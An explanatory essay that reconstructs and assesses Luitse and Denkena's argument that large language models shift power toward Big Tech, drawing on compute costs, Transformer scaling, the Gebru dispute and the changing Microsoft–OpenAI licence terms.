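# "The great Transformer": the argument that large language models deepen dependence on Big Tech

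## What the article argues, and the ideas it uses

In *The great Transformer* (2021), Dieuwertje Luitse and Wiebke Denkena argue that large language models, the kind of AI now behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are part of the business model of the largest technology companies and shift power further towards them. This is because the leading models need so much computing power that other researchers and developers may come to depend on the few firms that have it.

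The fourteen-page article appeared in *Big Data & Society* more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It came from the humanities faculty at the University of Amsterdam, which lists Luitse as a doctoral candidate in media studies. This account is based on the abstract and on later papers that describe the article.

### The basic terms

A language model is a record of which words tend to follow which. *Stochastic Parrots*, an essay by Sánchez García and Gasser for the magazine *Science for the People*, gives an example from the English Bible, where the words that most often follow "the beginning of" are "creation", "reign" and "world". A program can find this out by counting. A large language model (LLM) instead uses a neural network, a system that learns patterns from examples, and a very large body of text. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026)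 explains that developers first train the network to predict missing or following words across billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. They then train it further on smaller datasets to improve it at particular tasks. This second stage matters for the argument because it lets many people build different things on one expensive base.

"Compute" is the field's shorthand for the computing power needed to train and run a model. Besides chips, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) counts memory, networking, data centres, electricity, cooling, engineers' labour and repeated experiments among the costs of compute.

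People can use a model in roughly three ways, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) sets out for researchers. They can run it on their own machines or their university's. They can rent servers over the internet, which is called cloud computing and is provided mainly by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Or they can send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which *A University Framework for the Responsible use of Generative AI in Research* (2024) describes as a computer-to-computer interface. The customer sends text and gets text back, while the model stays on hardware that its provider owns or rents. The first two options require a copy of the model, so they are available only if the developer has released one.

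Political economy is the study of how economic arrangements and power shape each other. Applied to LLMs, it examines who can pay for a bigger network, who owns the machines, who collects the income and who sets the terms for everybody else, whereas a technical account explains why a bigger network predicts text better. The approach has earlier roots in the work of Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) cites his 1980 view that understanding a new technology requires looking into the power arrangements that allowed it to exist.

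### GPT-3, the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and Timnit Gebru

Luitse and Denkena's main example is GPT-3, a model that OpenAI presented in 2020. It was very large for its time. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) report that it had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. They give 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes for BERT, an earlier model from Google.

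That paper is also the best-known statement of the worries about bias and energy use that form the article's background. It argues that size creates problems of its own. Text scraped from the internet over-represents the people who write most of it, and a dataset too big to document is too big to check for prejudice. Readers take fluent output for meaning when the system has only recombined word patterns, which is why the paper compares it to a parrot. Research effort goes into scale instead of other approaches. Training also uses a lot of energy. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one Transformer model, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. However, that estimate is for an unusual procedure in which the computer also searched for the best network design. The researchers who made that estimate put an ordinary training run of BERT at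 1,438 pounds, or about two-thirds of a tonne, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

Part of Bender and colleagues' paper makes an argument very close to Luitse and Denkena's. Bender and colleagues write that financial costs "erect barriers to entry" and so limit who can contribute to the research. They cite an estimate that gaining a tenth of a point on a standard measure of translation quality could cost $150,000 in extra compute.

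Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team when she worked on this paper. *The great Transformer* states in its abstract that critical research on LLMs led Google to fire her in December 2020. Google gave a different account. Fortune (2020) reported that both sides agreed the company had asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, which she and her co-authors had already submitted to a conference.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces emails from Gebru and from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before the writing began, and had sent the draft to more than thirty researchers. She said her manager's manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper within days, and that nobody would tell her who had objected.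 Dean wrote that the team had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although the company requires two weeks. He said reviewers then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, which included naming everyone consulted in the review, and Google accepted "her decision to resign".

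Gebru said she had only asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she got back. Some of the reporting counts against Dean's reasons. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft and found that the draft did mention efforts to shrink models and measure bias, though it described them as insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher, said reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Google dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. The published paper names four authors and includes a note that seven people wrote it and that an employer required some of them to remove their names.

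Whether Gebru resigned or was fired matters less to the political economy than the undisputed fact that Google, which used an LLM in its search engine, asked its own researchers to withdraw a paper critical of LLMs. This shows an employer's power over its staff, but it is not evidence that a university laboratory paying for access to GPT-3 depends on its supplier, which is a different relationship. Money connects the two. Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the paper and had tenure at the University of Washington, pointed out that many top experts in AI ethics work at large technology companies because that is where the money is.

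### The argument in four steps

What follows is a reconstruction. The numbering, and the division into steps, are not Luitse and Denkena's own.

1. Leading language models need ever more compute. The Transformer, the network design that Google introduced in 2017 and that underlies most LLMs, started the race for bigger ones.
2. A few companies control the compute, the cloud infrastructure and the data that such models require.
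3. These companies turn the models into products by selling access through paid APIs and by granting exclusive licences.
4. Others who do AI research and development therefore come to depend on them, and power shifts in their favour.

The first and third steps closely follow the wording of the abstract. The second adds data and the cloud to the abstract's description of a field increasingly divided by access to large-scale computing power. These additions come from later descriptions, including one by Luitse herself. In *Platform power in AI*, Luitse (2024) cites the 2021 article when she describes the cloud platforms as suppliers of computing power at scale.

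Two of the links between steps in the argument need an extra premise. One is the link from step 1 to step 2, because high demand for compute does not by itself mean that only a few firms will own it (many industries use a lot of electricity without owning the power stations). The structure of the costs provides the missing premise. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes a loop in which firms that can pay the fixed costs up front build better models, the better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next round of infrastructure. If that is right, step 2 follows from step 1 over time, and the leading firms' advantage tends to grow.

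The argument also relies on an inference from step 3 to step 4. Selling a product creates customers, but they are dependent only if they have no good substitute and can't realistically make the product themselves. Steps 1 and 2 are meant to rule out making it themselves. Whether good substitutes exist depends on the market at the time, so this is the part of the argument most vulnerable to later events.

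The word "companies" also raises a complication, because OpenAI, which made GPT-3 and sold access to it, was not one of the giants that own the cloud. The case supports a claim about Big Tech only through Microsoft, which held the exclusive licence and supplied the computing. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, treats OpenAI as an example of a developer whose need for compute drove it into partnership with a cloud company. On that reading, OpenAI is on both sides of the dependence in step 4, since others depend on it and it depends on Microsoft.

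### Infrastructure and rent

Luitse and Denkena describe LLMs as "infrastructural components" for AI research and development, because other people build their own translation programs, search tools or experiments on them. A user who dislikes a finished translation program can stop using it, but people who build on an LLM depend on its owner's decisions. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes an everyday form of this problem, in which outside developers build critical parts of their work on interfaces they do not maintain, so a retired model or a changed policy can disrupt a business or a study.

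This is the sense in which LLMs can be "vehicles of power", a phrase from the article that Chaudhary and Penn (2024) quote in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*. They also quote its claim that command over this infrastructure "solidifies these companies' role as rentiers in the political economy of AI". A rentier is an owner who earns income by charging others for access to an asset, as a landlord does. A company that offers a model through an API does the same, since customers pay for each use and never receive the model itself. Chaudhary and Penn also connect this with colonialism and the manipulation of users, but they draw those links from other work, not from the 2021 article.

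The rentier claim has since expanded well beyond language models. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) reviews a book by Cecilia Rikap, who argues that almost all other firms must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft "intellectual rents" to compete.

The label is a stronger accusation than "seller". Part of any API fee pays for the chips and electricity used to answer each request, and part goes towards developing the next model. Economists would call only the remainder rent, the part that the owner can charge because nobody else can offer the same thing. Working out how large that part is requires figures on prices, costs and rivals, not just the existence of a paid API.

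### Dependence, concentration and monopoly

Three claims travel together in this literature, and they need different evidence.

A user, such as a laboratory, depends on a supplier if leaving would mean losing a lot of money, work or quality. This can happen even in a crowded market. A start-up that has built its whole product around one of twenty providers may find it very hard to move. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* warns researchers that users of OpenAI's proprietary models, once "locked in", could end up paying more for the same access.

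Concentration, measured by market shares, means that a few firms hold most of a market or resource. It makes dependence more likely but is not the same as dependence, because customers of three large sellers may still switch easily among them.

A monopoly is a market with only one seller. An exclusive licence to GPT-3 gives its holder a monopoly on that model, but not on language models in general if other companies sell models that do the same job.

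Writers often shift from one of these ideas to the next. Luitse glosses the concentration of power in "a small set of corporations" as "monopolisation", in brackets, though strictly this would be an oligopoly. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of Big Tech's presence in language research, reports fears of monopolies and supports them with the facts that Microsoft has an exclusive licence on GPT-3 and that most laboratories cannot reproduce such models. The second fact concerns dependence. Verdegem (2022), in *Dismantling AI capitalism*, argues explicitly for the full sequence, from a concentration of AI talent and compute to monopolisation.

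Luitse and Denkena are more careful, at least in their abstract. They assert that LLMs shift power towards Big Tech, but say only that the selling of GPT-3 raises questions about monopolisation and dependency. So evidence that several companies compete to sell language models would count against the monopoly claim but leave most of their argument intact. Their argument would suffer much more if users could cheaply do without all of those companies.

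### What a history and one case can show

The article's evidence consists of a history of the technical developments that led to LLMs and a study of how GPT-3 went to market. Both suit a claim about mechanism. The history can establish the order of events, for instance that the design behind the race to build LLMs came from inside a company with a commercial use for it. The GPT-3 study can show that a leading developer put its model behind a paid interface and licensed it exclusively, which is enough to refute the view that LLMs are purely scientific objects.

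Neither can show how common the pattern is. GPT-3 was the most talked-about model of its day, so it may not be typical. A single case also doesn't measure how many laboratories depend on such a model, how much switching would cost them, or what share of the price is rent.

A history that works backwards from GPT-3 also tends to suggest, wrongly, that language models could only get larger. "Stochastic Parrots" includes DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters, in its list of models. Bender and colleagues did not think such models solved the problem, since they still needed large amounts of data and considerable processing power. But that judgement was based on the requirements in early 2021, and the dependence in step 4 relies on such requirements staying high.

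## Why the Transformer favours those with the most computing power

Step 1 of the argument is that leading language models need ever more computing power and that the Transformer started the race to build bigger models. Both claims depend on how the Transformer changed training.

### One word at a time, or all at once

Before 2017, the best language systems mostly used recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each word it computes a new state from the previous state and the current word. In the sentence "The nurse who treated the twins was tired", it has to carry "nurse" through four more words before it reaches "was". It also can't start on the seventh word until it has finished the sixth.

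Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed this chain. Their Transformer relies on self-attention, which compares every word in a text directly with every other word. From each word the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query for "was" with the key of each word, which gives a score for each pair. It then scales the scores down and converts them into weights that add up to one. The new representation of "was" is the average of all the values under those weights, so in a well-trained network "nurse" should count for more than "twins". With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into tables Q, K and V, and with d_k as the length of each key, the whole calculation is:

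softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The calculation for "was" does not have to wait for the result for "twins", so the network can process all eight words together. During training, a mask hides later words, so the network can practise predicting every next word in a text at the same time without seeing the answers. When a Transformer writes new text, it still produces one piece at a time, because each piece depends on the ones before it.

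Vaswani and colleagues compare the two designs for a text of n words in which d numbers represent each word. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their formulas, which ignore constant multipliers.

| | Recurrent layer | Self-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must follow one another | n | a constant number |
| Work per layer | n·d² | n²·d |
| Work if n = 50 and d = 512 | 13 million | 1.3 million |
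| Work if n = 2,048 and d = 512 | 540 million | 2.1 billion |

Self-attention therefore takes less computation than recurrence only when the text has fewer words than the representation has dimensions. The formula also overstates the saving, because it leaves out the computation needed to produce the queries, keys and values. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives a fuller count of n²·d + n·d², which for the 50-word text is about 14 million operations, slightly more than recurrence.

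The Transformer's main advantage is that it can process all the words in a text at once during training. Most neural networks are trained on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do thousands of multiplications at once as long as none needs another's result. To train a recurrent network on a 1,000-word text, the chip has to work through 1,000 steps in order. Developers can keep it busier by training on many separate texts at once, but as Vaswani and colleagues point out, memory runs out when the texts are long. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes the trade-off: attention needs more computation as texts get longer, but training can run in parallel across the whole text.

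### A saving that grew with the budget

The Transformer began as a way to use less compute. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. It scored 28.4 on a standard measure of English-to-German translation, about two points above the best earlier system, with less than a third of the computation. A well-equipped university laboratory could have repeated the experiment.

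One possible reason the Transformer favours those with the most computing power is that its efficiency advantage grows with the amount of compute used. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers and small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a leading recurrent design) and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from an LSTM to an early Transformer would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. If that is right, a laboratory with a small budget gained much less from the Transformer than a company with a large one.

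The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest networks in the experiment had 29 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the multiples are sensitive to small errors in the trend. They also found very little research on scaling up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), put the Transformer's gain at only about sevenfold, a fifth of the total progress from better algorithms over nine years. It adds that this estimate could be too low if the Transformer's design also makes it easier to use more compute effectively, which is what step 1 requires.

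An obvious objection is that Google gave away any power the Transformer offered. It published the design for anyone to use, and a rival, OpenAI, made the most of it.

OpenAI's success with a design invented at Google counts against any version of the argument in which inventing the Transformer gives a firm control. It is weaker evidence against a version based on computing power, because OpenAI could copy the design for free but still needed Microsoft's machines to train GPT-3. The case also shows that the firm with the most hardware doesn't automatically win, since Google had plenty and the much smaller OpenAI got ahead of it by partnering with Microsoft.

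### The scaling laws

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), by a team mostly at OpenAI, gave developers a reason to spend more. The team trained Transformers of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss fell smoothly as they increased the parameters, the training data or the compute. The details of the network's shape made little difference.

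The curves are power laws, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same smaller factor. For compute C, used in the best way, the law is:

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

C_c is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Each further fall of 11 per cent requires another tenfold increase in compute. These are poor returns by most standards, but they are predictable, which matters a lot to a company deciding whether to spend millions on one training run.

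The same formula suggests a limit to step 1. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute has a loss only about 12 per cent higher, so on this measure it is behind but not shut out. The gap matters most where people want only the best model available, and the scaling laws don't show how often they do.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3.

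The advice turned out to be wrong. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same compute as their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but four times the data. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. Citing later findings, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the earlier mistake to Kaplan's team using models that were too small, leaving some parameters out of the count and keeping one training setting fixed when it should have varied.

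Even the revised rule doesn't hold in every case. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, reports later work in which the best ratio of data to parameters depended on the quality of the data. Developers also now train some models on far more data than the rule recommends, because a small model costs less to run once trained.

The revision weakened the idea that a model has to be enormous to be good, which helped everyone who wanted to run one, and it made large collections of text more valuable. A bigger budget remained an advantage, because under either rule the developer with more compute gets the lower loss.

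### What a training run takes

Kaplan and colleagues' paper contains a rule for estimating the cost of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

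6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 3.14 × 10²³, which differs slightly because it uses a more exact parameter count. This is more than 13,000 times the computation used to train the larger translation model of 2017.

A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a round figure used for illustration, would need about 100 years to train GPT-3. A thousand such chips would need about 36 days if they shared the work perfectly, and longer in practice because real chips lose time exchanging results. A laboratory training a model of this size therefore needs many connected chips for weeks.

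GPT-3 is small by current standards. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for the 2025 model Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. The thousand chips in the example would need almost 160 years to complete it. Newer chips are several times faster, but a thousand of them would still need many years.

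Developers seldom publish how much computing power they use to train their models, so more recent models may have used more than Grok 4. Epoch AI had to infer the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores, and marks the estimate as imprecise.

Most public institutions cannot afford to train the largest models. *LLeMpower* (Sathish, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the estimated $100 million cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with the research budgets of 149 countries. Using each country's largest annual budget between 1996 and 2021, it found that 58 countries could not have paid for the training with their entire budget. Only the United States, China, Japan and Germany could have paid for it with less than 0.1 per cent of theirs. Since GPT-4, the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold, according to Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*,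 which uses Epoch AI's data.

### The compute divide in research

If computing power determines who can take part in AI research, it should affect who publishes it. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) looked for this effect in 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They call unequal access to computing power the "compute divide".

In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, by a margin that surprised the field. AI researchers soon needed much more computing power, but most other computer scientists did not. Ahmed and Wahed therefore used 47 conferences outside AI to estimate how publishing at 10 AI conferences would have developed without the surprise, and compared that estimate with what happened.

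The 46 technology companies on Fortune's list of the world's 500 largest firms published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the estimate, and the 50 top-ranked universities published about 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published about 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published nearly 6 fewer. The companies gained mostly by working with universities, and they worked with the top 50 about six times as much as with those ranked 301 to 500.

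Two checks support the result. The effect disappeared when Ahmed and Wahed treated 2009 as the year of the surprise, and they found no effect at software engineering conferences. The study is less convincing on whether compute was the reason, because it measures compute with a single figure per year for the whole field. This means the study can't separate computing power from anything else that increased after 2012. The wording of the papers offers some further evidence. At one large conference, companies wrote more about deep learning, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation.

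Expertise and data are the main alternative explanations for the large companies' advantage, and Ahmed and Wahed treat both as part of it. Researchers don't fully understand why deep learning works, so much of the skill comes from experience and is hard to learn from publications. Large companies can afford to hire people with that experience. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors who left North American universities for such companies between 2004 and 2018. The companies also hold large datasets that outsiders can't use. These advantages reinforce one another, since experts often prefer to work where the chips and data are.

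Universities have almost stopped building leading models, which is much harder than publishing papers. The leading developers whose compute Epoch AI estimates are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's AI company, none of which is a university or public laboratory.

Ahmed and Wahed's evidence also casts doubt on the Transformer's role in the divide they describe, because that divide opens in 2012, five years before the design existed. They cite an OpenAI estimate that the compute used for the best-known AI systems doubled about every two years until 2011, and every 3.4 months from 2012. The later rate is nearly a twelvefold increase each year, faster than the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports for language models since 2020. The comparison is rough because the two series cover different systems (OpenAI's includes the game-playing program AlphaGo), but it gives no sign that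 the Transformer started the growth in compute or made it faster.

Step 1 should therefore be narrower. The race for compute was already under way in image recognition and games, and the Transformer extended it to language with a design whose performance kept improving as computing budgets grew. This is enough to support an argument about language models, but not the broader claim that one invention at Google tilted AI research towards large companies.

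### Cheaper training

The last objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. In the best-known example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. Many people took this as proof that building a leading model no longer required the budget of a giant technology company.

The figure covers only the price of renting the chips for the final training run, at an assumed $2 an hour each. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries. These omitted costs can be large. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news publication Transformer, a researcher at Epoch AI describes the big companies as "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find out which training methods work.

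The objection is still sound, and GPT-3 illustrates it even without the example of DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run by dividing the number of operations by the speed a chip actually achieves, then multiplying the resulting hours by the rental price. If the chip in its formula, which has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40 per cent of that peak and rents for $2 an hour, GPT-3's training run takes about 220,000 chip-hours and costs around $440,000. Sathish and colleagues list it at $5 million. This saving comes from hardware and prices alone, before any improvement in method.

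Algorithmic improvements may help small developers less than the usual figures suggest. A common estimate is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, and argue that most of the rest appears only in very large training runs.

Defenders of the argument reply that the leading companies spend what they save on even larger runs, so the most advanced models stay just as far out of others' reach as training costs fall. The growth in training compute since 2020 fits this, but OpenAI's GPT-5 does not, because its final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute in total once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion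 in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

The reply is stronger if it refers to total spending on compute rather than the size of single training runs. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of that money pays for answering customers' requests, so the figures don't measure training costs.

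It is harder to show that spending rose because training became cheaper. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents an economic model in which lower prices lead customers to adopt more demanding uses, raising total demand for compute. But the model covers the use of AI, not its training, and the paper tests it only with simulations and does not use company accounts. Spending could also have risen because investors and customers supplied more money.

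Falling costs help anyone whose needs stay the same. A hospital that wants a model about as good as GPT-3 could now afford the chip time to train one, or download an open-weight model. University groups, however, may be unable to "reproduce, scrutinise, or challenge" companies' claims about their newest systems, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, though they can study smaller models and more efficient methods.

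## Selling access to a model: paid APIs and the GPT-3 licence

OpenAI and Microsoft's announcements from 2019 and 2020 show that GPT-3 was turned into a product, as step 3 of the argument claims. They are much less clear about whether the income counts as rent.

### From investment to product

OpenAI needed money for computing before it had anything to sell. In July 2019 it announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, called a product the most obvious way to cover costs, but said that building one would change the organisation's focus. OpenAI planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. In the joint press release, Microsoft (2019) added that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In *Microsoft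 Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*, Bass (2019) pointed out that the investment also brought Microsoft a prominent cloud customer.

Less than a year later, OpenAI built a product after all. On 11 June 2020 it opened its API to a limited group of testers, including Reddit and the study app Quizlet (OpenAI, 2020). Customers could steer the model by giving it a few examples of what they wanted, or train it further on their own data, and build the result into their own products.

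OpenAI reviewed every application built on the model before launch, assessing its risk and how freely its users could generate text, and cut off uses it judged harmful. Outside researchers could apply to an academic programme, which began with very few places and soon had tens of thousands of applicants.

OpenAI later told a US government agency that it had released its previous model, GPT-2, in stages and published the full model once it saw no significant misuse. It gave three reasons for keeping GPT-3 behind an API instead. The income would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used a copy. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by withdrawing access, which is impossible once people have downloaded a model.

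The second reason is a serious reply to Luitse and Denkena. It starts from the same premise about computing costs, but the conclusion is the opposite: renting out access spreads the technology more widely than giving it away. This was probably true for small companies in 2020, which could pay for a few thousand requests but not for the hardware to run a model with 175 billion parameters. But wider use can also deepen dependence, because each new customer builds on something that OpenAI can change or take away, and the control that lets OpenAI cut off spammers also lets it cut off any other customer.

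### What the licence added

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) announced the licence the same day without using the word "exclusive". It said the licence was for Microsoft's own products and services, and that nothing would change for API customers.

API customers could send requests to GPT-3. Microsoft's licence, by contrast, gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model" so that it could build the technology directly into its products, according to a Microsoft spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI's Astonishing GPT-3 Model*. The companies did not disclose the price, and Gizmodo could not establish exactly what the exclusivity covered.

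Microsoft's licence did not give it a monopoly on GPT-3, because OpenAI went on selling access to the same model. More importantly, customers who bought access from OpenAI were still using Microsoft's machines, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Azure and ran the API there.

### How much of the income is rent

OpenAI's finances are weak evidence that its API fees contain much rent in the economists' sense. Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*, reports that market watchers see thin margins, continuing losses and an agreement that gives Microsoft a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. The losses make it hard to say that API fees far exceed the cost of the service, but they don't refute the rentier claim, because a company can collect rent and still lose money if it spends everything on the next model.

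OpenAI also owns little of the infrastructure behind the service it sells, and rents the rest. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that the company's capital spending was only $46 million a quarter.

Microsoft fits the description better. It took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to its annual filing (reported in Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the following quarter it took in $10 billion, about 11 per cent of its revenue and more than it made from Xbox (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

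These sums mix two kinds of income. Azure fees pay for machines that Microsoft has to build, power and replace. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue is the closest thing to rent in this case, because Microsoft collects it even when OpenAI uses another company's machines. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the arrangement had always covered revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers.

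Even so, part of that share is a return on money that Microsoft put into OpenAI when nobody knew whether the technology would sell. Microsoft doesn't publish its profit margin on the OpenAI business either, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the $24.1 billion is rent. The rentier claim is plausible for Microsoft's revenue share but unproven for API fees, the more familiar example.

### How the contract loosened

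The companies have renegotiated their agreement several times since the start of 2025. The table shows how the main terms changed.

| Date | Where OpenAI could get computing power | Where customers could reach its models by API | Microsoft's rights to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | Azure only | Azure | Exclusive licence to GPT-3 |
| 21 January 2025 | Elsewhere too, but Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | Azure only | Use in its own products, under a contract to 2030 |
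| 28 October 2025 | Any supplier | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Extended to 2032, exclusive until artificial general intelligence |
| 27 April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |

In January 2025 Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere (Microsoft, 2025).

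That right ended in October, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 per cent at about $135 billion and committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had described in 2019 as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each at the level of a world expert. An independent panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI.

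The agreement also permitted OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, so whether it could give a model away depended on its contract with a cloud company.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a deal with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it subject to conditions. OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud services, and use about two gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips.

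At that point customers could still reach OpenAI's models by API only through Azure. The Amazon deal fitted within the Microsoft contract because the service planned for Amazon's customers would be "stateful", keeping track of earlier work, whereas a stateless API treats each request as new. Microsoft said that any stateless requests arising from the partnership would still run on Azure.

The distinction lost most of its importance two months later, when an amendment of 27 April 2026 allowed OpenAI to sell all its products on any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence continues to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms. It stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft at the existing percentage until 2030, up to a total cap. These payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI achieves AGI. New OpenAI products still launch first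 on Azure, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.

Investors seem to have thought the exclusivity had value. Microsoft's shares fell by about 3 per cent on the day, while those of Amazon and Google's parent company rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

### From one supplier to a few

The amendment removed the feature that made GPT-3 a striking example. Within six years of the 2020 licence, it was clear that one cloud company would not permanently control the leading models.

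OpenAI depends on large cloud companies more generally. Its announced commitments to Microsoft and Amazon in the deals of 2025 and 2026 total $388 billion, and both suppliers are also shareholders. If OpenAI left one of them, it could lose investment as well as having to move its computing. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reports, citing a GeekWire analysis, that Amazon's remaining $35 billion investment lapses if the cloud partnership ends.

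Microsoft also depends on OpenAI for about 70 per cent of its AI business, according to Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. This gives Microsoft, the supplier, reason to make concessions to OpenAI, its customer, and may help to explain why it gave up so much. Step 4, in which power shifts from everyone else towards the cloud owners, does not easily account for a customer this strong.

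Few other customers have such leverage. A start-up that uses OpenAI's models can now choose among clouds, which may get it a better price or save it from moving its data, but it still can't get a copy of the model.

### Downloading a model instead

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the main alternative to renting. Their value as an alternative depends partly on how far they trail the best closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its index of general capability, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated three months.

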